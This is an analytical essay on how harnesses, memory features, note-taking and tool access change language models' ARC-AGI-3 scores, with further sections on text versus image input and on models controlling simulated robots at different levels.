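Even this comparison is rough, since most of the fee pays people for their time and for coming to the centre. ARC Prize also estimated that the electricity a brain would use in a 90-minute session costs about 0.6 cents. This estimate makes people hundreds of thousands of times cheaper, but it compares the price of a commercial service with the cost of a brain's energy alone.

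Time doesn't affect the score either. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and nobody could play for more than 30. A model can spend much longer on a game without losing points.

The most important omission is probably the thinking between moves. People in the study had no notepad or programming tool. *Schema*'s harness has a model write the rules of a game as a program, which it can use to try out moves without playing them in the real game. In one example, the search examined 2,496 positions and returned a plan of 15 steps. RHAE counts only the steps that the model carries out in the game. There is a good argument for this, since people also imagine moves before making them, and working out a plan from known rules is part of what the games are meant to test. But few people could consider thousands of positions in their heads. If a model uses fewer moves than a person, the move count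 can't show whether it learned the rules faster or learned them equally fast and then searched far more thoroughly.

### Testing the world model directly

RHAE is only indirect evidence of a player's world model. A player can finish a level quickly without understanding all of its rules, or understand them and still plan badly. Some researchers have therefore tried to test the world model directly.

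In AutumnBench, players explore a grid world before they learn what task they will have to do in it. *Benchmarking world-model learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which has 43 grid worlds and 129 tasks. The 517 people tested did better than the three language models.

This design has an advantage over counting moves because players who don't yet know the question can't concentrate on the few rules needed to win. One of the tasks, filling in a missing frame, also requires little planning, so a wrong answer is fairly good evidence that the player misunderstood the world or forgot part of it. Another task, reaching a given state, is closer to ordinary play and depends on both knowledge and planning.

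*Schema* can check a world model more precisely, because the model has written it down as a program. The harness replays all the recorded moves through the program and compares the predicted result of each move with the actual result. In one game, the program predicted 138 of 139 moves correctly. The model examined the failed prediction and revised its rule, and the new program got all 139 right. A prediction counts only if it is fully correct. This matters because most of the screen stays the same from one move to the next, so a program that always predicted no change would get most of the cells right.

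A program could pass the test of replaying old moves just by storing a list of everything that has happened so far. The harness therefore also compares predictions with results during play, and cancels the rest of a plan as soon as one prediction is wrong. In MazeBench, Astra learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it or it reaches ordinary ground. Roughly 25,000 moves later, it entered an icy maze it had never seen, added the new layout to its program and planned a 38-move route to a gem. Every prediction along the route was correct.

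That is much stronger evidence of a world model than a low move count, but researchers can get it only from players that write their rules as a program. They can't run the same check on a person, or on a model that keeps its understanding in ordinary notes or hidden reasoning. AutumnBench's questions work for all of these players, so they are better suited to comparing models with people.

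## How memory and surrounding software change the score

In the summer of 2026, the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got three different scores on the same 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. It scored 13.3% in ARC Prize's harness and 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings that affect what the model can remember. In the Schema harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, it scored 95.35%. Zeng and colleagues, who built Schema, replayed any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score, which somewhat inflates their figure.

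### What a model forgets between moves

On each move, ARC Prize's harness sends the model the current frame as text and turns the reply into an action. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the reply can be ordinary text that contains the name of an action, or a short structured command. To click on a cell, the model must also give two coordinates between 0 and 63. If a structured command is invalid, the harness has the model try again, so a formatting error should not ruin a game.

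What the harness keeps from one move to the next has a much larger effect. A reasoning model first works through the problem in text that its developer usually keeps hidden, and then writes a visible reply. In its prompt, which *ARC-AGI-3* prints in full, ARC Prize tells the model, "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The reply does not include the hidden reasoning, and OpenAI found that the harness discarded this reasoning after every move, so the model could see only its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them.

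Suppose a model presses a key and notices that a red block has moved towards a gap in a wall. In its hidden reasoning, it works out that six more presses will fill the gap, but its reply contains only the name of the key. On the next move, it sees the block one square further along and a record of the key press, but it has lost both the idea about the gap and the plan. It has to work them out again, and it may settle on a different plan and move the block back. The model may therefore fail a game it is able to solve, because the solution takes seven moves and it loses its plan after each one.

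The model also lost access to its older moves, because the harness deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells. If each cell takes up a digit and a comma, a frame needs about 8,000 characters, and the conversation reaches the limit after roughly 21 frames. The sixth level of the game vc33 takes about 50 moves, so by the end of it the model could no longer see how the level began or what it had learned on the first level.

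### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI changed both with two settings. Retained reasoning keeps the model's hidden reasoning in the conversation. The harness only has to send back the previous response's ID, so the tester never needs to see the reasoning. Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. OpenAI trains its models to work this way and uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool.

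With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games almost tripled, and the model wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every move. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in ARC Prize's tests. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. By that estimate, the two settings raised Sol's score from about a quarter of the average tester's to about four-fifths.

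OpenAI reported that the model played more coherently once it kept its reasoning, and that compaction then improved the score further. But it published only one score for both settings combined, so the size of each effect is unknown. OpenAI was also testing its own product, although anyone can repeat the experiment because the games are public and the settings are available to all customers.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied that he rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that a company offers to all users of its API, the interface through which other programs use its models. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" when companies offer different settings, but considered it acceptable as long as testers clearly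 report the settings and the cost.

The claim in The Decoder's headline is doubtful because the two models' scores came from different sets of games. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% a few days earlier on the 55 semi-private games. In ARC Prize's original harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the new settings had raised both scores by the same factor, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, less than Opus 5. ARC Prize's documents conflict about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as deliberately easier, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder. Sol's higher original score on the public games fits the first description.

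### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Since September 2026, ARC Prize has reported results under two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that each model's developer designed, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction. By default, neither harness gives the models additional tools, such as a way to run code.

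The official scores below are for the semi-private games. When the test launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok 4.20 at 0.10%. Claude Opus 4.8 later raised the record to 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* also announced a new version of the prompt, which more explicitly invites the model to write down context for its next move.

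That seemingly small change affects what a forgetful model depends on. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a paper on harnesses, argues that changing the description a player receives creates a different environment, even if the underlying game stays the same, and that comparisons between players should keep the description fixed. By this strict standard, even the scores from ARC Prize's common harness do not all come from the same test.

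ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol, dated July 9, and 30.16% for Opus 5, dated July 24. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games no model had solved before, and that ARC Prize credited its lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan more independently. But people disputed whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it had, a difference in memory explains some of the fourfold gap between the two scores.

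GPT-6 Astra followed on September 2, with best scores of 62.7% under the Standard harness and 99.9% under the Provider Adapter. On November 17, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% under the Provider Adapter.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, acknowledges that TNW did the same and points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. That is still a gain of about 55 points in two months, and the other 37 points came with the change of harness.

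The budget also varies. ARC Prize limits each run to $10,000. Because Opus 4.8 went over that limit, ARC Prize announced a maximum cost for each game. Astra's cheapest run cost $17,332, so ARC Prize evidently made an exception. A slow model that has to stop when the budget runs out can lose points for games it might have finished.

The harness still makes a big difference for the latest models. The table gives their scores from Faisal's report on the December 4 ARC Prize results, except for Claude Fable 5.2's second score, which comes from ARC Prize's dated list. The list doesn't name the harness, but the second score is presumably from the Provider Adapter, since it is higher than the 81.2% that Fable 5.2 scored under the Standard harness.

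| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads under the Provider Adapter. With the adapter, all three models score so close to the maximum that the test barely separates them. Under the Standard harness, their scores differ by up to 31 points, so it is now the better of the two for ranking models, provided it measures the ability people are interested in.

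### Reasoning effort and the need to write notes

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, from no hidden reasoning at all to the maximum.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
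| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Under the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort makes almost no difference to the score. More effort even makes a run cheaper, probably because the model needs fewer moves. Under the Standard harness, scores rise steadily and substantially from low to maximum effort, but the model scored twice as high with no hidden reasoning as with a little.

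ARC Prize does not explain this dip. One possible explanation is that a model without hidden reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward in full. At low effort, some of the model's reasoning is hidden, and the harness discards it. The model may also write less in its reply, so it would start the next move with less of its earlier reasoning than a model that reasons only in the reply. At higher effort, the model can work out the lost ideas again or think more carefully about what to write down.

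Chance may also have contributed, since ARC Prize runs each test once instead of averaging several runs. But 17.7 points on 55 games equals almost ten complete games, which is a lot to attribute to chance. The run without hidden reasoning cost the most in the table, which is equally consistent with longer replies and with more moves.

In the first row, the score rises from 35.2% in the Standard harness to 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. If the model produces no hidden reasoning in this row, the adapter has none to preserve, so the improvement probably came from compaction or some other difference in how the two harnesses store the conversation. Losing old frames and notes may have hurt Astra at least as much as losing its hidden reasoning. TNW also highlighted this row, because Astra without hidden reasoning in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard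 harness.

Even when Astra solved a game under the Standard harness, it used more tokens than it did with the adapter. In the 167 cases ARC Prize counted where Astra solved the same game at the same effort level in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Overall, runs with the adapter were about 3.7 times as fast.

Given these results, the Standard harness may partly test how well a model writes notes. ARC Prize partly intends this, since it leaves the model to decide what to preserve in its visible notes. Anything the model will need thirty moves later has to be in those notes, and if the harness still deletes old messages as it did in July, the model must also keep copying the important points into new replies. A model that understood a game but wrote poor notes would look as if it had never understood the game.

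If so, the confound that wordless games were meant to remove has partly returned. The games contain no words, but a player can do well only if it can describe them to itself in writing. This is an inference from the scores, and ARC Prize has not shown it. The writing need not be good English, because Astra's notes were mostly in a compact, code-like shorthand.

Whether this makes the score unfair depends on what one thinks the games should measure. Millière and Rathkopf count something as a side issue if it lowers the score and is independent of the ability being tested. The need to write notes clearly lowers the score, because removing it raised Astra's result by 37 points. It is less clear that note-writing is independent of that ability, because choosing what to remember is arguably part of learning a game, for people as well as models. But the people in ARC Prize's study did not need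 notes, because they remembered what they had been thinking a moment ago. A model in the Standard harness is in a position more like that of someone with severe amnesia who relies on a notebook.

Experimenters could test whether poor notes cause a low score by swapping notes between models. For example, Gemini 4 Argon could take over a game halfway through, using notes written by Fable 5.2. If Argon then played nearly as well as Fable, its own poor notes would be the likely cause of its low Standard score. If it still played badly, something else would be the cause.

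### Harnesses built for the games

Researchers had found that software could raise a failing model's score before any company's memory features became part of the dispute. The Duke University harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35. The harness keeps a record of the game and lets the model write Python code to search it, so the model can look up what happened the last time it pressed a certain key without rereading every old frame.

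*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from TR87 that Opus 4.6 could read the frames and use the interface well enough, and had lacked only the right strategy. But the harness also gave the model access to its own past, so better memory may explain as much of the improvement as better strategy. Either way, the original score of 0% greatly understated what the model could do on that game. Access to its past was not enough on BP35, which most people also failed to finish.

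Symbolica AI, which also worked with the games before the launch, handled the same problem differently. In its harness, Arcgentica, a coordinating model leaves the playing to other models. It gives them tasks and they send back short summaries, so the coordinator's context never fills up with frames. Both harnesses solved all three games that were public at the time.

ARC Prize keeps such harnesses out of its official scores, but they are hard to separate from general methods. Searching a record with code and summarising a long history are useful for almost any long task, and compaction, which Chollet accepts as a general setting, is similar to Arcgentica's summaries. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best ideas from harnesses will move into the models' APIs and finally into the models. It gives the example of written reasoning, which outsiders first used as a technique with GPT-3 and which later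 became part of OpenAI's o1. In December, ARC Prize gave first place in its paper competition to Alexis Fox, an author of the Duke harness, and colleagues for an approach in which a model uses code to search its complete history.

Some reported gains from harnesses are hard to compare with official scores. TNW writes that a harness from Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. The 30.2% is an efficiency score, and a model can clear every level while wasting many moves, so the two results are not on the same scale.

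### Which score measures the model

ARC Prize says it keeps the Standard harness because a shared interface compares models from different companies on equal terms, and because a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Standard harness also exposes weaknesses that a company's software would hide, such as a model's inability to decide what to write down.

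OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use the model. It trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them in a situation they were not trained for and that customers of ChatGPT and Codex never encounter. OpenAI adds that it had previously traced another surprisingly low score on a public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the reasoning.

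TNW reports that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on, so a customer can have almost the same system that scored 99.9%. This weakens TNW's objection that an assembled system earned the score, while the product on sale is a model.

A shared setup can suit some models better than others. Compared with the Provider Adapter, the Standard harness lowers Fable 5.2's score by about 16 points, GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30 and Gemini 4 Argon's by 48. These differences may reflect how well each model manages its own memory. They may also reflect how far each company trained its model to keep its thoughts in hidden reasoning, which would have little to do with how well the model learns a new game. But under the Provider Adapter, each company supplies its own memory features, so a ranking compares those features along with the models.

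The Provider Adapter gives better evidence than the Standard harness of whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game. Retained reasoning and summaries contain only what the model has found out about the games while playing, so it still has to make every discovery itself. This distinguishes the adapter from a harness with built-in strategies for the games, or from ARC Prize's program that replays human moves. A high score under the Standard harness is impressive because the model had less to work with, but a low score could mean either that the model did not understand the game or that it forgot what it had understood.

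The Standard score may be more useful to someone who wants models to hand work over to each other. If one model works on a project for a day and another continues from its notes, the second can't see the first one's hidden reasoning, so the quality of the notes matters a great deal.

A fair comparison with people is another reason to use the adapter. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give people and models the same test procedure, so that neither has an advantage. Human testers kept whatever thoughts they could remember from one move to the next, but a model in the Standard harness does not keep all of its own.

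## What models write to themselves while they play

Between moves in a wordless game, a language model reasons in prose, code or its own shorthand. Researchers can read much of this writing and learn more about a failure than they could from a score of zero. But the amount of writing also raises the question of whether the way a model thinks affects its score.

### What GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got wrong

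In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing the public games, and described its method in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The two models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, and a coding model compared the player's written reasoning with that strategy to find where the player went wrong. A person then checked the findings.

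Both models failed most often by noticing what a key did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By its fourth step, Opus knew that one key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two actions into a plan, and it scored 0%.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, as when GPT-5.5 treated the maze game ls20 as Breakout. And both could win a level without understanding it. In ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleports the active character. The level was easy enough that the mistake didn't matter. The second level requires the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

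Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it, even if it was wrong. In cn04, it discovered that it had to rotate a piece and then place it, but then pursued signs of progress unrelated to the goal. GPT-5.5 considered more theories but committed to none of them. In ar25, where pieces move together with their mirror images, it correctly described the mirror effect, then guessed that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

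This contrast is less certain than the shared failures, because ARC Prize obtained the two sets of reasoning in different ways. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" designed to make it describe its interpretation of the game more explicitly. A model that has to keep explaining its interpretation may well mention more possibilities. The harness may also have contributed. If it discarded GPT-5.5's hidden reasoning after every move, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model had to form its theory again each time, which would look very much like an inability to commit to one.

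Written reasoning can also misrepresent how a model chose its move, so the reasoning is most convincing where the moves match it, as in ka59.

### Decoding one of Astra's notes

GPT-6 Astra's notes from September 2026 look very different. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and turn coloured mechanisms. At one point, Astra wrote:

"extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1"

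The 8 and the 10 are colour numbers from the grid. The note is a plan to lengthen the colour-8 mechanism to 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to 2, then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to 1. A few moves later, Astra recorded where the controls were. Its entry "14+=(59,11)" gives the position of a control for the colour-14 mechanism, 59 cells from the left and 11 from the top. The plus sign presumably means the control lengthens the mechanism.

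In its recorded reasoning, GPT-5.5 repeatedly reconsidered what kind of game it was playing. In its note, Astra treated the kind of game as settled and recorded only the objects, their lengths and the order of the changes. ARC Prize has seen other models use similar shorthand, but found Astra's more precise and compact. However, ARC Prize chose these examples itself and didn't test whether the notation helps Astra play or is just how a model writes once it understands the game.

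The shorthand has some features of a language, though it isn't English. Each instruction has a verb, an object and a quantity, and their order affects the meaning. A person playing s5i5 could look at the mechanisms and picture the same sequence without naming anything.

### Writing the rules as a program

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Duke University harness that lets a model use code to search a log of its game. After every move, the harness logs the move, the resulting board and the model's summary of its plan. The prompt is about 30 lines long and does not require the model to build a simulation of the game.

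Models often build a simulator of the game they are playing. In the game m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze at the same time. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that predicted where each move would take both blocks, and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. With the log, it scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without it.

Astra's programs for finding routes, dealing with guards and predicting patrols in the maze game tu93 also came from a run in PRO-LONG. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

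The tools make a large difference. When Fox and colleagues let GPT-5.5 only read the log, it scored 23.1% on the public games, with a limit of 500 moves per game. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and writing and editing files to 41.2%. Python added 11 points, so part of a high score in this harness reflects programming skill.

Schema, the July 2026 harness from Zeng and colleagues, requires such a program. The model first has to decide which cells belong to the same object and which properties of the objects matter. It can then write rules, check them against its recorded moves, and search for a plan.

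Zeng and colleagues report 98.98% on the public games with Claude models. As with Sol, they gave low-scoring games a second attempt, this time switching from Opus 4.8 to the stronger Fable 5. Some games took up to 3,000 moves. Fox and colleagues rescored the published runs with a limit of 500 moves per game and got 84.4%. PRO-LONG with Fable 5 reached 82.1% under the same limit, counting the better of two runs, and used about a quarter as many tokens (weighted by price).

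It isn't clear that the program itself helps. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of one agent on the public games. One kept its theory of the game as text. Another also had to keep it as a working program. The other two had to keep a program too and were regularly prompted to simplify it, and one of them also had to make the program reproduce every recorded frame exactly.

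With GPT-5.5, the text version beat the plain program version at both levels of reasoning effort. The version with exact checking came first in every condition, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version finished every level in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. All four versions could run Python, so Rodionov did not compare players that use code with players that don't. But the results suggest that a program is worth writing mainly when the model checks it against what happened in the game, and that a theory in plain text is otherwise about as good.

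### Taking the notes away

To test whether GPT-5.5 needs its written notes to play well, Fox and colleagues erased all the files it had written each time they called it. Its score fell from 24.0% to 19.9% without the log, but hardly changed with it, going from 41.2% to 40.7%.

So a model can do without its own notes if it has a complete record of the game. But that record included the model's summary of its plan for every move, and erasing the files didn't erase its conversation, so it could still read much of what it had written. It could also reason at length before each move. Similarly, Astra could still reason in its visible reply when its hidden reasoning was switched off. None of these experiments restricted the model to writing only the name of its move, so they can't show how well it would play without writing.

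### Whether it matters how the model thinks

One reading is that none of this affects the score, because only the moves count, and a player who hasn't worked out the rules won't make the right ones, however it thinks. People also solve puzzles in different ways, and nobody marks a person down for talking through one under their breath.

The best support for this reading is that models have succeeded in several media. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from MIT that shows the model pictures instead of numbers and doesn't let it run programs. The model reasons in ordinary English, keeps two files of notes, and can look back at any earlier frame and enlarge part of it. In this harness, Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games, with 57.4% fewer moves than the human baseline, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99%. Sol has therefore come close to a perfect score both by writing programs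 about grids of numbers and by describing pictures in English. It probably couldn't have done both without finding out how the games work, unless it already knew them. Han and colleagues can't rule that out, because both models came out after the public games.

On a more sceptical reading, the games test reasoning with symbols and very little of the perception and action people use to solve them. A list of numbers describes the board completely, every move has an exact effect, and nothing happens while the player thinks. People recognise a key or a wall at a glance, while Astra in PRO-LONG wrote programs to pick out the objects, which was possible only because the game world is so orderly.

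VISTA also supports this reading. Han and colleagues tested Sol on 39 visual puzzles from BabyVision that involve tracing a path through a maze or following one line through a tangle. Sol averaged 63.2% over three runs, against 92.3% for adults. The same model in almost the same harness had scored 99% on ARC-AGI-3. It also scored at least 120 in each of three runs on ten of the AI GameStore games, where the median person scores 100. So a model can play unfamiliar-looking games better than most people and still be much worse than they are at following a line by eye.

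I therefore expect the score to predict performance on other tasks where a model has to discover exact rules, such as using unfamiliar software, much better than on tasks in a cluttered kitchen.

### The same game as text and as a picture

Experimenters can measure how much perception matters by keeping a game the same and changing how it is presented to the player. With older models, pictures usually hurt performance. *Orak* (2025) tested models on commercial video games, including Super Mario and 2048, and reports that they did substantially worse with only screenshots than with a text description, even though the screenshots contained all the same information. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B solved about 10% of a set of spatial puzzles from text alone and 2.8% when it also received a picture.

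A model whose score drops like this may still be able to see the picture. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that models are much less likely to reason step by step when the same text arrives as an image, and identifies this as the main cause of their lower scores. Training them on reasoning written for the text version narrowed the gap. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) found that, on average, only 18% of the components several models used for a task were the same for its text and image versions. A good score on a text grid is therefore weak evidence that such a model could do the same task from an image.

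*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports the opposite problem on ARC-AGI-3. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20 in several formats. With the raw numbers, it used 200 to 300 moves and never finished. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves, and with a picture, a description of the layout and Python, it needed 6. The human baseline is about 10. Each format had only one trial, so the exact numbers mean little, but a difference this large is unlikely to be pure chance.

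The paper's other main experiment doesn't really support its conclusion that perception, rather than planning, holds models back. On a harder level of ls20, the model failed with screenshots alone, but finished in 6 moves when it also had a briefing on what the objects were for and how the game worked, which the player is supposed to discover. This shows that the model could plan once it knew the rules, but it doesn't show that poor perception had kept it from finding them. In 23 other games, the paper's software measured shapes and distances perfectly, yet it guessed what objects were for correctly only 6% to 50% of the time, depending on the type of object. A player mostly has to learn what objects are for by acting.

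Han and colleagues provide better evidence because they ran all 25 public games and added one change at a time. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness, text grid | 13.33% |
| Pictures instead of text | 47.32% |
| More moves and time allowed | 51.66% |
| One continuous conversation, with compaction | 65.82% |
| Two files of notes | 70.05% |
| Access to all earlier frames, with zoom | 94.10% |
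| Exact colour values of chosen pixels | 99.00% |

Perception may not explain all of the jump from 13.33% to 47.32%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the text score is ARC Prize's, while Han and colleagues ran the model through OpenAI's Codex. Memory may also explain part of the gain. A picture takes up about 308 tokens and the same board as text about 4,000, so using pictures leaves the model more room for its reasoning.

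Han and colleagues made a fairer comparison with the full harness, replacing the pictures with text grids and changing nothing else. The score stayed about the same, but the model needed slightly more moves and used 71.9 million tokens per game instead of 30.7 million. The scores were so close to the maximum that a small effect of the format would be hard to see. Still, it evidently matters little whether a strong model that can look back at what happened receives these games as numbers or as pictures.

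That holds only when the pictures are simple. When Han and colleagues rendered the games in 3D, the score fell to 84.12%, and the number of moves rose from 9,126 to 20,640. Because the games were the same, most of the extra moves must have come from difficulty seeing what was going on. RHAE counts these moves the same way it counts moves wasted on a wrong theory of the rules.

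## Choosing how a model controls a robot

When a model in a grid game decides to go left, the piece moves exactly one square left. A robot can slip or miss the object it is reaching for, so a model controlling one can make the right decision and still fail. How often this happens depends largely on how much of the movement the model has to control.

At the lowest level of control, the language model sets the force of every motor many times a second. At the highest, it gives directions to a controller, a separate neural network already trained to walk or grasp.

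| The model's job | What others supply | What success mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Setting motor forces | The body and its sensors | Balance, timing and, in real time, speed |
| Commanding the hand's movements | Software that moves the joints to match | Locating objects and correcting small errors |
| Writing a control program | Any functions the program can call | Programming and knowledge of physics |
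| Training a controller | A learning algorithm and a simulator | Choosing what to reward and judging the results |
| Steering a trained controller | Balance, walking or grasping | Finding the way and noticing when the controller is wrong |

Berman and colleagues tested twelve models at these levels, in bodies ranging from a pendulum to a humanoid. A model's score depended as much on the body and the type of control as on the model itself. The overall score ran from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, but it averages over nearly all the bodies and levels, so it can't show what either model is good at.

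### From motor forces to trained legs

A four-legged robot needs a new command about 83 times a second to stay upright. A model that doesn't reason first takes 2.5 to 5 seconds to produce one, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulator while the model chose its next forces. Their scores for direct control of legged robots measure how well a model would do if it were fast enough, and no current model could match them on a real robot.

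Even with the pause, direct control went badly. Opus 4.6 could keep the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 joints, balanced when the robot was already standing, but couldn't get it to stand up. Several models did much better when they wrote a program to set the forces. Programs written by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview balanced the robot for nearly two seconds, which the experimenters considered long enough to show stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good programs, but were far behind when they set the forces themselves.

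Slow replies can't explain that difference, because the simulator waited for them. A more likely reason is that a program applies the same rule at every step, while a model that picks each set of numbers separately may be inconsistent from one step to the next. Whatever the reason, a test of direct control alone would have missed much of these two models' knowledge of how to balance a robot.

The humanoid, with 29 joints, was too hard for the models to control at any of the lower levels. No model got it to stand up from the floor.

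When a trained controller moves the Go2's legs, the model only has to choose how fast the robot walks and turns. Berman and colleagues built eleven navigation tasks for this setup, including a maze, a search for a hidden red sphere and a walk back to the start from memory. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100, and Opus 4.6 about 40. The models handled simple routes but lost track of where they were on longer ones. Someone watching a video of a successful run might credit the model with the walking, which the controller does.

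### A pinball task that no model had seen

In TwinFlipper, Berman and colleagues' pinball task, the model controls a set of flippers. The score is the total time the ball spends above a certain height without touching anything, before it drops below the flippers. Hitting the ball as hard as possible gives some airtime, but bouncing it gently and repeatedly gives much more. For comparison, the researchers also kept two standard problems that models may know from training data, balancing a pendulum and controlling a one-legged hopper.

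All the models did poorly when they moved the flippers directly. When they wrote programs, the newer Claude models did better than the older ones, mainly because they improved more after a failed attempt. On their first attempts, the older models were about as good and sometimes very slightly better. Learning from a failed attempt is close to what the wordless games are meant to measure.

The pendulum results followed much the same pattern, except that many of Mythos Preview's first attempts were already good. That could be due to recall or to better engineering. Comparing the pendulum with TwinFlipper can't separate the two explanations, because TwinFlipper is more chaotic as well as less familiar. A closer comparison would alter the pendulum task, for instance by giving the pendulum an unusual distribution of weight, and check whether the first attempts got worse.

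TwinFlipper also shows that the type of control can change a ranking. When the models trained a controller by reinforcement learning, only GPT-5.4 consistently produced a competent player, although it had done relatively poorly at the other levels. The differences between models were much smaller on the pendulum and the hopper.

### An arm with and without a trained controller

In the simulated kitchen, where the model commands the robot's hand directly, Berman and colleagues gave each model 200 attempts, five at each of 40 tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark for robot arms. The models succeeded in 0 to 5.5% of their attempts, and Mythos Preview scored highest with 11 successes. These results predate models released in or after September 2026.

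Time pressure mattered less here. The study's appendix reports that the simulator kept running between calls, but an arm on a fixed base doesn't fall over while it waits for the model's next command. Partial successes were more common than full ones. Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but finished fewer tasks, because it made more mistakes and adjustments.

The experimenters then added MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a network trained on robot data to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Every language model completed far more tasks with MolmoAct than alone, including the older models that had almost never succeeded without it.

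But MolmoAct did better still without any language model. To find out what a language model contributes, an experimenter has to compare two scores:

*contribution = score of the model with the VLA − score of the VLA alone*

On the 40 standard tasks, this was negative for every model tested. Mythos Preview lost more than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did because it too often overruled the VLA when accepting the movement would have worked.

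A model could keep this loss small by accepting all of MolmoAct's movements, which requires no judgement. So Berman and colleagues used the same kitchen scenes to make three new tasks, which MolmoAct failed every time. The older Claude models accepted its movements about as often as before, so they apparently could not tell when it was wrong. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 accepted far fewer. Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a substantial share of the new tasks. The exact rates are uncertain with 36 attempts per model, but a success on these tasks can't be due to the VLA alone. A full account would also need each model's score on the new tasks without the VLA.

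### Finding out what went wrong

A model that fails to put the plate on the stove may have misjudged where the plate was, moved clumsily or chosen the wrong steps. Berman and colleagues tested the first possibility by giving the models extra visual aids. One was a cursor that the model could move over the hand camera's image to find out what object was at that point and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, this help raised Mythos Preview's successes from 3 of 50 attempts to 16 of 50, and every other model also improved considerably.

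So at least part of the low score came from trouble locating objects. Depth maps and coloured outlines of objects made little difference, which suggests the main problem was not the amount of visual information. The models needed a specific fact in a form they could use. Likewise, on the Go2, a compass reading in degrees helped every model in every setup tested, while a picture with depth marked in colours did not.

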